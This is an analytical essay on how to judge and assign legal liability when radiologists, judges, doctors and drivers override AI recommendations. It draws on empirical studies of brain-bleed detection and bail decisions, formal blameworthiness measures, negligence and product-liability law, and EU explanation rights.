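Whether 9.5% is low enough to ignore depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard rule under which a radiologist acts on a suspected disease when the odds of it exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. If a missed bleed is 20 times as harmful as an unnecessary check, the odds must exceed 1 to 20, a probability of 4.8%. The radiologist's 9.5% is about twice that. Counting each unnecessary check as one unit of harm, leaving all 105 patients unchecked causes 200 units from the ten missed bleeds, while checking them all causes 95 units from the unnecessary checks.

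The radiologist is probably right that there is no bleed, but should still order a check, such as a second reading or a repeat scan. If the radiologist signs the report without one and the patient is harmed, the fault lies in the decision not to check, even though the reading itself may have been competent.

The answer changes with the false discovery rate. If three quarters of the flags are false, 400 flagged scans contain 100 bleeds, and the radiologist misses 10 while correctly clearing 285. A rejected flag is then right only 3.4% of the time, and the check is no longer worthwhile. The same reading of the same image can therefore justify a check with one product but not another, so mock jurors have a sound reason to care about an AI's error rates. The decision also depends on how much harm the check does. In the stroke case, a check delays t-PA, and if that delay does more than about a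 tenth as much harm as a missed bleed, the radiologist should report without waiting.

### How often rejected flags were right

*Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues, 2025) studied three commercial systems for detecting brain bleeds in 67 Moscow medical organisations between 2022 and 2024. Radiologists could open the AI's results while writing their reports. Two experts later reviewed a random sample of 3,409 scans. In 305 of them, the AI flagged a bleed and the radiologist reported none. The radiologist was right in 293 of these cases and the AI in 12, so about 3.9% of the rejected flags were correct.

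These radiologists did far better than the doctor in the first example because they were more accurate than the software. They found 98.9% of bleeds, compared with 95.9% for the AI, and raised 4 false alarms, compared with the AI's 293. Nine of the twelve bleeds they missed were small. One patient was a 45-year-old man who had fallen after drinking. The AI found and outlined a bleed between his skull and the outer lining of his brain, but the radiologist did not report it.

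Some of the 305 were probably not overrides, because using the AI was optional. Khoruzhaya and colleagues say that the radiologists had access to the AI results in the twelve missed cases but, for unknown reasons, did not use them. The 3.9% figure therefore combines flags that radiologists considered and rejected with flags that they never opened.

The study also found that the radiologists and the AI never missed the same bleed, but the numbers are too small for this to be evidence that they fail in different ways, as the study presents it. The radiologists missed 12 of 1,101 bleeds and the AI missed 45, so independent errors would produce about 0.5 shared misses on average, and finding none is what one would expect.

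*Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) tested three products on 3,902 head scans taken at a Stockholm hospital in 2022. Each scan already had a report from an on-call radiologist, usually a trainee, and another from a specialist who reread it within days. Neither had seen the AI's output, so their disagreements with it were not overrides. The study does not state how many of the AI's false alarms the on-call radiologist had also raised, so the Stockholm shares below are ranges calculated from its totals.

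| Reader and AI | Bleeds flagged by the AI that the reader missed | False flags the reader did not share | Share of rejected flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow radiologists, three systems | 12 | 293 | 3.9% |
| Stockholm on-call reader, anonymous product B | 3 | 73–94 | 3–4% |
| Stockholm on-call reader, Aidoc | 17 | 18–39 | 30–49% |
| Stockholm second reader, Aidoc | 6 | 22–39 | 13–21% |

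Rejecting a flag from Aidoc would therefore have been far more likely to be a mistake than rejecting one from product B. Aidoc found more of the bleeds that the on-call reader had missed, and only a fifth of its flags were false. Specialists would have been wrong less often because they missed fewer bleeds. Had the readers seen the flags, they would probably have looked again and found some of the bleeds they had missed, so a smaller share of considered overrides should turn out wrong.

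Product B resembles the software in the second example, because nearly half of its flags were false. But only 3–4% of its rejected flags were right, which is below the 4.8% threshold for a check and well below the one in ten expected from the example. The share was lower because Product B and the on-call reader tended to miss the same bleeds. Product B found 64% of all bleeds but only 3 of the 24 that the reader missed. If their errors had been independent, it would have found about 15 of those 24. The bleeds it flagged were mostly ones the reader had also found, so when the two disagreed, the flag was usually false.

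In both examples, correlation makes disagreements rarer and the more accurate side more likely to be right when they occur. This worked against the doctor in the first example, where the AI was more accurate, and works in the radiologist's favour here. A hospital can find out which side is more accurate by having someone review a sample of its own disagreements. Khoruzhaya and colleagues suggest verifying the AI's positive findings at the end of a shift, which would take little effort but come too late for a patient waiting for t-PA.

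### How well radiologists and judges use their discretion

These records contain error counts but not experts' reasons for departing from advice. Agarwal and colleagues investigated those reasons in an experiment with 227 professional radiologists, who diagnosed chest X-rays from a set of 324 patients, with or without an AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, measured by agreement with a panel of five chest specialists. Yet seeing its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average, whereas seeing the clinical history did. The predictions helped when the AI was confident or the radiologist was unsure, and made diagnoses worse when the AI was unsure or the radiologist was confident.

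The researchers found that the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own reading. They also found that the radiologists mistakenly treated the prediction as independent evidence, although it came from the same image they were looking at.

The first example shows how underweighting leads to bad overrides. A doctor who is 80% sure has odds of 4 to 1 of being right. A contrary answer from an AI that is right 90% of the time should divide those odds by 9, which leaves a 31% chance that the doctor is right. Suppose the doctor gives the AI's evidence half its proper weight, which in this kind of model means dividing by 3, the square root of 9. The doctor then feels 57% sure and overrides the AI, sincerely believing that the odds favour it. (The half is an illustration and not an estimate from the experiment.)

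Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, hospitals should assign most cases either to a radiologist or to the AI, and seldom to a radiologist who sees the AI's predictions. There would then be few overrides to account for, because most patients would get only one assessment. The conclusion depends on the algorithm and the readers. The AI in the experiment dates from 2019 and used only the X-ray, so a newer system that also reads the clinical history would reduce the radiologists' advantage.

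Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied real bail decisions by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city, covering 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020. The judges decided whether defendants went free before trial, and by law they could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. An algorithm scored that risk and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. They still took the advice into account, and Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, also finds that lenient recommendations made lenient bail decisions more common.

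A judge may override the algorithm simply because they want to release more people than its designers did. To separate this preference from skill, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, for example, the researchers estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. An estimated 69% did worse than a random draw would have, though that estimate has a standard error of 14 percentage points. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points.

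The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a court could not tell the two groups apart by counting overrides alone. The stronger judges seem to have made better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also put too much weight on an out-of-state address. They detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else on pretrial release had been accused of a serious violent crime.

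Angelova and colleagues say that automated decisions would substantially reduce misconduct, which could support taking discretion away from most judges. But automation would also take it away from the judges who improve on the algorithm. The estimates for individual judges are mostly too imprecise to identify those judges reliably, and they are even less useful for determining whether a particular override was a mistake.

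### Why the right answer often stays unknown

Angelova and colleagues had to estimate these results because the court sees how defendants behave only if the judge releases them. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, call this the selective labels problem. The "label" is the outcome that would show whether the prediction was right.

In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, about 10 in every 100 cases ended in detention against advice and about 9 in release against advice. A single new arrest might be enough to make one of the releases look wrong. The detentions, which were more than half of the overrides, could never be exposed as mistakes because no one could see what the defendants would have done if released.

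Ludwig and Mullainathan reject the assumption that detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records, because the judge may have seen something in the detained defendants that the records do not contain. But with no assumption, the possibilities run from every detained defendant behaving well to every one offending, and the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

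Angelova and colleagues narrowed this range by using the way the court assigned cases. Defendants arrested at the same time and place were assigned to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar people. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score. How those defendants behaved shows roughly what would have happened if other judges had released similar defendants too. This method estimates averages for large groups and cannot show what any one detained person would have done.

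A missed bleed may also never be discovered, because doctors mostly order further tests when they suspect something, and a radiologist who dismisses a flag removes a reason to investigate. A small bleed may heal without anyone knowing that the AI was right. Many chest conditions have no definitive test. Agarwal and colleagues point out that only imaging, surgery or an autopsy can confirm an enlarged heart, which is why they used a panel of specialists as their standard. Panels can also leave errors undetected. In Stockholm, both radiologists and all three products marked 3,517 scans as clear, and nobody reviewed those scans again, so any bleed that all five missed remains uncounted.

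Experts reviewed the rejected flags in Moscow and Stockholm, but a hospital that relies on complaints to find missed bleeds cannot tell whether one in 25 of its rejected flags was correct or one in three.

### Measuring blameworthiness

If a justified override can fail a third of the time, blame should depend on the odds at the time of the decision. Halpern (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, written with Max Kleiman-Weiner, turns this idea into a formula. It compares the action a person took with an alternative, using the probabilities that held before the person acted:

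δ = max(0, probability of the harm given the action − probability of the harm given the alternative)

If the alternative was no safer, δ is zero. Otherwise, the formula reduces δ when the alternative would have cost the person more. Halpern gives the example of Bob, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Tom's death was certain if Bob did nothing and avoidable if he acted, so δ is 1, but few people would blame Bob. The degree of blameworthiness is therefore

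δ × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

where N is a number larger than the cost of any available action. Whoever applies the formula chooses N, and a larger N makes cost count for less. The person's overall score is the highest one that any available alternative produces.

In the first example, if the harm is a wrong diagnosis and overriding and deferring cost the same, a doctor who was 80% sure and overrides has a 69% chance of being wrong, compared with 31% for deferring, so the score is 0.38. A doctor who was 95% sure and overrides has a 32% chance of being wrong, compared with 68% for deferring, so the score is zero, even if the AI turns out to have been right. Had this doctor deferred, the score would have been 0.36, even if the resulting diagnosis was correct.

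The result changes if the confident doctor could also have asked a colleague. Suppose asking would have cut the chance of error from 32% to 10%, and the extra effort reduces the score by a quarter. The doctor's score is then about 0.17. The doctor was right to trust their own judgment over the AI's, but is still somewhat blameworthy for not asking the colleague.

The score also depends on whose probabilities go into it. The doctor who gave the AI half its proper weight believed that overriding was safer. The score is zero on that doctor's probabilities and 0.38 on the correct ones. Halpern's definition uses the agent's own beliefs and assumes they are reasonable, but it leaves open what a doctor can reasonably believe about an AI whose error rates are undisclosed. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) uses a standard of what each party ought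 to know. The paper applies this standard to the AI, but it suits the doctor as well. A doctor who ignored published error rates would then get the higher score, while one whose hospital withheld them might not.

The formula can rank choices by how avoidable the harm was, but it can't establish fault on its own. When three quarters of the flags were false, a rejected flag was right 3.4% of the time and a check was not worthwhile. A radiologist who sensibly skips the check still gets a small positive score, because the check would have made a missed bleed less likely. To decide whether someone should have chosen differently, a reviewer also needs a threshold, like the 4.8% in the second example.

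Schölkopf and Jin also propose rules for assigning responsibility for a particular harm. In their model, an AI decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person. They ask whether the harm would also have occurred if people had made all the decisions. If so, they call the harm inevitable, and the person who decided the case is responsible if the AI had passed it on. If people alone would have avoided the harm, the AI and whoever designed the mechanism for passing cases on are responsible.

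These rules fit overrides badly. A doctor who rejects correct advice would have made the same mistake without the AI, so the rules count the harm as inevitable even though following the advice would have prevented it. They then hold the doctor responsible for all 180 cases in the first example in which the AI was right and the doctor was wrong, including those that score zero under Halpern's formula. They never assign responsibility to the hospital that set the policy on overrides.

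Schölkopf and Jin's general measure is more useful for that purpose because it applies the same comparison of probabilities to policies. For the doctor who is 95% sure in half of all cases and 65% sure in the rest, the best of the three policies is to override only in the confident half, which leads to 75 errors per 1,000 cases. A hospital that banned overrides would have 100 errors and a score of 0.025 before any discount for cost. A hospital that let the doctor override at every disagreement would have 200 errors and a score of 0.125.

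## What the law asks of the expert

A court hearing the patient's claim against the radiologist decides whether the patient has proved duty, breach, causation and harm. The AI's correct flag helps the patient prove some of these elements more than others.

### The claim against the radiologist

The expert's duty of care is rarely disputed. A radiologist who reports on a scan owes the patient reasonable care, even if they never meet and software has also analyzed the images.

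Most of the argument concerns breach. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, a 2026 article on English law by Amelie Berz of the University of Oxford, traces the test of whether a responsible body of practitioners supports the defendant's conduct to *Bolam* (1957), and the requirement that their view have a logical basis to *Bolitho* (1997). *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Anderson, Torreggiani and colleagues, 2020) describes a 1995 case in which only 11 of 1,000 surgeons would have chosen the defendant's operation, and the court considered that enough. The radiologist's lawyers would therefore look for competent radiologists who, shown both the scan and the flag, would also have reported no bleed.

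The AI's flag is evidence of what the radiologist knew. English courts hold defendants to any relevant knowledge they had beyond the ordinary, so a radiologist who saw the flag cannot ask to be judged as if they had not seen it. The flag also affects how much care was required, which courts decide by weighing how likely harm was, how serious it would be, how burdensome precautions were and how useful the defendant's activity was. How much a flag raises the risk depends on what share of the product's flags are false.

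No court would calculate that risk exactly, but English judges have objected when a doctor left a small risk of grave harm unchecked. In *Marriott v West Midlands Health Authority* (1999), which Berz cites, failing to refer the patient was logically indefensible because the possible harm was so serious. The patient with the missed bleed may therefore have a stronger claim over the lack of a second reading or repeat scan than over the original reading.

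Finding a bleed later proves that the AI was right, but it doesn't prove that a careful radiologist would have accepted the flag that day. If it did, radiologists would be legally at fault even for overrides that were probably correct given what they knew at the time.

Even if the court finds that the radiologist breached their duty by closing the alert without reopening the images, the patient must still prove causation by showing that a second look would probably have changed the report. If the bleed was so faint that most careful radiologists would have missed it twice, the carelessness made no difference. The AI's detection of the bleed helps the patient because it shows that the images contained enough information for software to find it. The radiologist can reply that software detects patterns people cannot see. That reply is weaker if the breach was a failure to order another scan,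 which might have shown the bleed plainly.

The patient must then show that the physician would have withheld t-PA after a different report, and that the drug made the injury worse. Compensation covers only the damage beyond what the original bleed would have caused.

Causation is harder to prove when the disagreement is about treatment. Dr. Parker withheld a blood thinner against the AI's advice, but the AI may have been right only in the sense that similar patients do better on the drug. Courts are reluctant to treat such statistics as proof about one person. Berz discusses litigation over oral contraceptives in which an English court considered whether a doubled risk could establish causation. The reasoning is that if an exposure more than doubles the risk of an injury, more than half of the injuries among exposed people would not have happened without it. By that test, withholding the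 blood thinner would have to more than double the patient's risk of death, but an AI can be right to recommend the drug even if it reduces the risk by much less.

### Juries, judges and experts

The elements of negligence are similar in the United States and Germany, but different people decide whether the doctor was careful. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) compares the two systems. In the United States, each side hires its own medical experts, and a lay jury usually decides which account of reasonable practice is more persuasive. In Germany, judges examine the evidence more actively and routinely appoint an independent expert. That expert's opinion often decides the case, and experts hired by the parties carry less weight. The burden of proof generally falls on the patient in both countries.

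In an American trial over the missed bleed, the patient's expert might call it obvious and the radiologist's expert might call it subtle. Jurors who cannot read a CT scan would have to choose between them, and could take the AI's flag for an impartial third opinion. A German expert can read the scan and works for neither side, but still knows that the patient had a bleed, so hindsight can still bias the expert's judgment. A court could reduce this bias by having the expert read the scan among others, with the same flags the radiologist had and no information about what happened next.

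### The protection of standard care

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, analysed how American law would treat a doctor who uses AI to choose a treatment. Their example was a chemotherapy dose for ovarian cancer. The AI recommends either the standard dose or an unusual one, the recommendation is right or wrong, and the doctor follows or rejects it. Of the eight resulting scenarios, four involve a rejection:

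| AI's recommendation | Was it right? | What the rejecting doctor gives | Result | Likely liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Yes | Unusual dose | Injury | Yes |
| Standard dose | No | Unusual dose | Good outcome | No |
| Unusual dose | Yes | Standard dose | Injury | No |
| Unusual dose | No | Standard dose | Good outcome | No |

The AI was right in both scenarios that end in injury, but the doctor is probably liable only in the one where they did not give standard care. According to AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, Price and colleagues concluded that the safest legal use of AI was to confirm decisions doctors would have made anyway. This gives doctors little incentive to follow an unusual recommendation that would help the patient.

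In a passage that HealthExec quotes, they predicted that following AI advice over standard care would become a legal defence well before courts held doctors liable for rejecting AI advice.

Under their analysis, the radiologist has less protection than the oncologist. An oncologist who rejects an unusual dose can point to a guideline that recommends the standard one. No guideline recommends leaving a visible bleed out of a report, and the AI's flag was not an unusual recommendation. The radiologist has to defend the quality of the reading by showing how competent radiologists respond to flags. If most of them reopen the images and this one did not, the argument from standard care favours the patient.

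### Whether better AI creates a duty to follow it

Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau argue in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019) that the protection doctors get from following standard care will not last, because the standard changes as competent doctors adopt new tools. New medical devices often spread slowly because they bring new risks, require training or cost too much for smaller hospitals. Diagnostic software avoids most of these obstacles, since a hospital can send its images to a computer anywhere. Even expensive equipment can become compulsory. An MRI machine can cost $3 million, but it serves so many patients that failing to use one is malpractice in many cases.

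Froomkin and colleagues argue that once software is demonstrably better than doctors at a diagnosis, not using it will be negligent. This change would come quickly in states that apply ordinary negligence principles to doctors. It would come later in states where following custom is a defence, because the software would first have to become common. The American Law Institute's 2024 revision favours the first approach by letting juries reject outdated customs. Many states also protect doctors who follow a respectable minority of their profession, but Froomkin and colleagues think this defence would fail for a minority that simply refuses to modernise.

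A duty to use the software would pressure doctors to obey it. Froomkin and colleagues say that a doctor who overrides a machine with a significantly better chance of being right takes "a terrible malpractice risk". They warn that if doctors stop disagreeing, the databases used to train later systems will fill with the machines' own diagnoses, and errors will become harder to find. They would therefore define the standard of care to require meaningful human participation, and they call for new rules on overrides.

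Their argument is more convincing about using AI than about following it. They accept that a doctor who believes the AI's diagnosis is wrong has a duty to step in. But every doctor who overrides the AI after careful thought believes this, so the argument does not distinguish the overrides the law should require from those it should punish. Comparing average accuracy does not distinguish them either. In the earlier example, letting the less accurate doctor override the AI only when confident produced fewer errors than forbidding overrides.

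Many courts would look to standard practice, and doctors do not yet treat AI as part of it. Medical Economics (2025) describes focus groups in which 18 surgeons from the United States and the European Union did not consider AI part of the current standard of care, though many expected it to become so. Eighteen surgeons are too few to show what a profession does, and radiologists have used such software for longer, so a court would need evidence from the specialty concerned.

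Berz argues that statistical superiority alone should never create a duty to follow AI. She would require several conditions:

- Regulators have approved the system, and the doctor is using it within its intended scope.
- A body such as England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has endorsed it, or it has become accepted professional practice.
- The doctor can understand, in clinical terms, why it produced this recommendation.

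Even then, the doctor could depart from the recommendation but would have to give a reasoned explanation, much as English courts already expect from a doctor who departs from a clinical guideline. The doctor might explain that the patient differed from the patients on whom the developers tested the system. General unease about AI would not be enough. If any of the conditions were not met, the doctor would keep full discretion, and Berz thinks no liability should follow if the doctor used it reasonably and openly.

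This moves much of the work of judging an AI system from individual doctors to institutions that have the data to do it. It also gives the court in the scan case specific facts to check. If NICE had endorsed the product for detecting brain bleeds and the display had outlined the suspicious area, the radiologist would have to explain why they thought that area was not blood. If the software had reported only that the scan was abnormal, the third condition would probably not be met.

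A weaker supporting argument from Berz is that a system which outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular doctor, so the patient would have to show that the AI was better than that doctor in that case. But the standard of care is objective, as she explains elsewhere, and a below-average radiologist cannot ask for a lower one. The argument could therefore help only a radiologist with an outstanding record.

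The condition about explanations also needs a limit. The lack of an explanation is a good reason not to make a doctor adopt an AI's diagnosis, but a poor reason to let the doctor ignore it. Berz says that doctors who accept AI advice may have a duty to investigate further when the stakes are grave and the output has no discernible rationale. Doctors who reject such advice should have the same duty.

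### Recording the reasons

A court can assess an explanation more easily if the doctor wrote it down at the time. Anderson and colleagues suggest that radiologists record why they ignored an alert. They rely on *Dunne v National Maternity Hospital* (1989), in which the Irish Supreme Court accepted that doctors can honestly differ about which treatment is better. They argue that the same defence might protect a radiologist who mentions the marked lesion and disagrees with the software, but might not protect one who says nothing about it.

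The analogy is imperfect because *Dunne* concerned differences of opinion between doctors, and software holds no honest opinion. A note proves that the radiologist saw the flag, which helps the patient if the reason given for overriding it is poor. But without a note, a careful radiologist may be unable to prove that they considered the flag.

Anderson and colleagues worry about the extra work of writing a note for each rejected flag. In the Moscow sample, this would have meant about nine notes per 100 scans. That seems manageable for one product that detects one condition, but a radiologist who used ten such products would spend far more time on notes and would probably start copying the same sentence into all of them.

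The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, adopted guidance on the use of AI in April 2024. Under the guidance, doctors who depart from an AI's recommendation should document their reasons and be prepared to defend them, and those who follow one should also be able to give reasons. The reason for disagreeing should generally be that following the advice would not have met the standard of care. That test is hard to meet in close cases, where competent doctors could reasonably follow the advice or reject it.

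The guidance does not bind the state boards, though a board could adopt it and a patient's lawyer could cite it as evidence of good practice. Advice from a medical defence organisation, which helps doctors respond to claims, has no greater legal force. The main sources differ in status as follows:

| Source | What it asks for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| German Civil Code | A record of essential measures and their results | Binding; courts presume that an unrecorded essential measure did not happen |
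| UK General Medical Council | Clear records of findings and decisions | A professional duty; serious breaches can threaten a doctor's registration |
| Federation of State Medical Boards | A documented rationale for departing from AI advice | Guidance |
| Anderson and colleagues | A note on why the radiologist ignored an alert | The opinion of individual doctors |

In England, the effect of a missing record depends on whether anyone had a duty to keep it. Berz contrasts two cases. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), the court treated a worker's evidence more favourably because his employer had failed to carry out compulsory noise measurements. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* (2012), a call log was missing, but nobody had a duty to preserve it and the court gave the claimant no similar benefit. A hospital that deleted AI results it had a duty to keep would therefore be in a worse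 position than one with no such duty. In either case, the patient would still have to prove negligence.

### Whether patients can demand an explanation

A patient harmed by an override may want an explanation without suing anyone. European law appears to offer two ways to get one, but legislators designed both mainly for people affected by what an AI recommended.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) concerns significant decisions based solely on automated processing. People subject to such decisions can obtain meaningful information about the logic involved. Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, points out that the human oversight that protects patients may also weaken their claim to an explanation, because a clinician usually makes the final decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed this gap in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment,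 which treated a credit score as an automated decision because lenders relied on it so heavily. That ruling does not help the stroke patient, because the radiologist did the opposite of what the software recommended.

The GDPR's general right of access is more useful here because it applies whether a person or an AI system made the decision. The patient can ask the hospital for the personal data it holds, which should include a stored flag and any note the radiologist wrote about it. But the right covers only existing data, so it does not oblige anyone to supply reasons the radiologist never wrote down.

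The EU's AI Act has its own right to an explanation in Article 86, which lets a person ask the deployer what role the AI played in a decision and what the main elements of the decision were. Article 86 covers only decisions based on systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which include emergency triage systems and some systems that assist courts. Ankolekar presents the Act as giving patients a legal basis for seeking explanations of medical recommendations, but software that detects bleeds normally counts as high-risk because it is a medical device under Annex I, so Article 86 does not cover the radiologist's report.

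Article 86 might apply to a triage nurse or a judge who overrode a listed system, but a court would have to decide. The article covers decisions taken "on the basis of the output", and a person who rejects an output has arguably decided on some other basis. The decision could still be covered, though, because the output was part of the procedure and the article requires an explanation of the AI's role in it.

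The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Union postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for those in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those in products covered by Annex I. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the same dates. Article 86 was not postponed, so it appears to apply already. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk were postponed, so it is open to dispute whether anyone can use the Article 86 right before December 2027.

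One of the postponed duties requires deployers to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months. Hospitals will not have this duty for bleed-detection software until August 2028. An English patient generally has three years to bring a claim, so a hospital could comply with the Act and still delete the log before the claim arrived. The logs will also record what the software did, but not why the radiologist disagreed.

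The law could change further. The text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) allows the European Commission to limit some duties where product-safety law gives equal protection. These include the duty to design systems so that people can override them, but not the hospital's duty to keep logs. The European Commission (2025) has separately proposed changing the Act's list of product laws as part of its reform of medical device rules.

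For treatment decisions in Britain, the law of informed consent may give patients more than either European right. Doctors must tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives, and explain uncertainty. Dr. Parker would have to discuss the blood thinner if it was a reasonable option, whether a person or an AI system had recommended it. The patient would then hear the reasons and could disagree with them before the decision was made.

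### The driver's duty

Under English law, drivers owe other road users the care of a reasonably competent driver, whatever their own experience. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the Court of Appeal held a learner to the same standard as a qualified driver. Drivers also cannot use the *Bolam* defence, which protects professional judgment. The court decides for itself what a careful driver would have done, even if other motorists would have done the same as the defendant.

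Suppose a car detects a pedestrian at night and begins to brake. The driver sees nobody, presses the accelerator to cancel the braking, and hits the pedestrian. As with the scan, the fact that the system was right does not prove negligence, but its warning gave the driver a reason to slow down. Slowing on an empty road delays the driver by a few seconds, and a collision could kill someone, so a driver who cancelled the braking without looking properly would have little defence. The case is harder if a lorry was close behind, because braking sharply would also have been dangerous.

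Drivers also have much less time than radiologists. British and American courts make allowance for someone who has to react to a sudden emergency, unless their own carelessness caused it. A driver who had one second to judge an unexpected warning could rely on this allowance, but a driver who had ignored warnings for the past minute could not.

Under Britain's Highway Code, drivers should not rely on driver assistance systems or let their concentration drop. Ignoring that advice is not an offence in itself, but a court can take it into account. The advice supports a driver who overrides a system only if the driver checked the road first.

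A person using driver assistance is responsible for the driving throughout, so taking over from the system does not change their duty. Taking over from a car that legally drives itself does change it. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how an authorised vehicle drives while its self-driving feature is engaged, but they lose that protection for what they do after taking control. If the car was about to avoid a cyclist and the person steers into the cyclist instead, they are responsible as any other driver would be.

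## When makers, hospitals and carmakers share liability

The patient with the missed bleed can also sue the hospital and the software's maker. The maker can answer that its product found the bleed. To win against the maker, the patient must show that the product was unsafe in some other way, and that a safer one would have led the radiologist to report the bleed.

### What can be wrong with a correct flag

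A patient who sues the maker for negligence has to show that it was careless, but in a product liability claim it is enough to show that a defect in the product caused the injury. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which revised the EU's product liability rules, treats a product as defective if it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect. Courts must consider the product's instructions, its foreseeable use and, if its very purpose is to prevent damage, any failure to fulfil that purpose. The maker would say that the software fulfilled its purpose by flagging the scan. The patient could argue that it failed because it gave so many false alarms that doctors came to ignore it.

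A patient who blames false alarms needs to know how many of the hospital's flags were false and whether this radiologist had started dismissing flags because of them. A log showing that the radiologist closed forty flags in a row, each within seconds, would help. The maker will answer that fewer false alarms would have meant more missed bleeds. Such software usually gives each scan a score and flags those above a threshold. If this scan barely passed, a stricter threshold would have removed the correct flag too, and the radiologist's report would have been the same. If it scored far above the threshold, a stricter one would have kept the correct flag and removed many of the false ones that led the radiologist to ignore it.

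The patient might also compare product B with a competitor. In the Stockholm comparison, a fifth of Aidoc's flags were false, compared with nearly half of product B's. American courts often ask for a reasonable alternative design, and a rival product can be evidence that one existed. Under the EU directive, a product is not defective merely because a better one is on the market, so the patient would have to argue that product B's error rate was unacceptable in itself.

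If the warning was late, timestamps may show when the software finished its analysis and when the alert reached the screen. The maker will blame any delay between the two on the hospital's network. A warning can also be unclear, as when the software reports an abnormal scan without showing where the abnormality is. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a device class for triage software, which alerts clinicians to urgent scans but by definition does not mark a location on the original image. The maker of such software can argue that it sold what the FDA allowed. The patient can reply that the maker could have sought clearance for software that marks the location.

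FDA clearance does not usually prevent a claim against the maker. The FDA clears many imaging products because they are substantially equivalent to an existing device, and the Supreme Court allowed claims over a device cleared that way in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996). Makers have much more protection under *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) if the device went through the stricter premarket approval process.

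The software might also give **no usable information about confidence**, for example by showing the same icon for doubtful and near-certain findings. The patient would have to prove that the maker could have displayed a reliable confidence level, and that the level for this scan would have made a careful radiologist look again. The maker may answer that its internal scores are not probabilities and would have misled users. If the score for this scan was low, raising the issue hurts the patient's case, because displaying the score would have given the radiologist another reason to reject the flag.

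A claim that the maker **withheld error rates** has a similar weakness. A radiologist who knew that most flags were false would have been even more inclined to dismiss this one. The claim is stronger if the radiologist thought the flags were less accurate than they were, perhaps because an update had halved the false alarms and the maker told nobody. It could also succeed if the hospital would have arranged second readings after learning the true rate.

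The maker may answer that it published the software's sensitivity and specificity. But the false discovery rate, the share of flags that are false, also depends on how common bleeds are. If sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, about 31% of flags are false at a hospital where one scan in five shows a bleed, and about 68% where one in twenty does. The maker cannot know how common bleeds are at every hospital, but it can explain how to calculate the false discovery rate.

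American makers can also invoke the learned intermediary rule. Under this rule, the maker of a prescription drug or device generally fulfils its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient, provided the warning is adequate. A patient who alleges poor training must identify what the radiologist didn't know and show that it mattered. For example, nobody may have explained that clicking on the alert would outline the suspected bleed. The maker would respond with its training records, or a contract that made the hospital responsible for training.

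### What the hospital answers for

The simplest claim against the hospital is that it is vicariously liable for the radiologist's negligence. This claim fails if the override was reasonable, and it may also fail if the radiologist was not an employee. Many American radiologists belong to separate practices, and a hospital can often avoid liability for them unless it led the patient to believe they worked for the hospital. In England, patients treated by the National Health Service (NHS) normally sue the hospital trust rather than the doctor.

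Hospitals also have duties of their own, which matter most when a careful radiologist worked under bad conditions. In *Bull v Devon Area Health Authority* (1989), a hospital ran its services on two sites and took too long to get a senior doctor to a woman giving birth to twins. The second twin suffered brain damage, and the Court of Appeal held the health authority liable for the delay. One judge added that a lack of resources is not necessarily a defence to a claim that a service was unsafe.

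A patient could use the case to argue that a hospital should give radiologists a way to get a second opinion at night. The patient would have to show that reasonably run hospitals do so, that this radiologist would have asked for one, and that the second reader would have found the bleed in time. The second point may be hard to prove, since a radiologist who felt sure there was no bleed would not have called a colleague. A stronger argument would be that the hospital should have sent every rejected flag to a second reader automatically. In the Moscow sample, that would have meant about 25 extra readings for each missed bleed, a burden the hospital could ask the court to consider.

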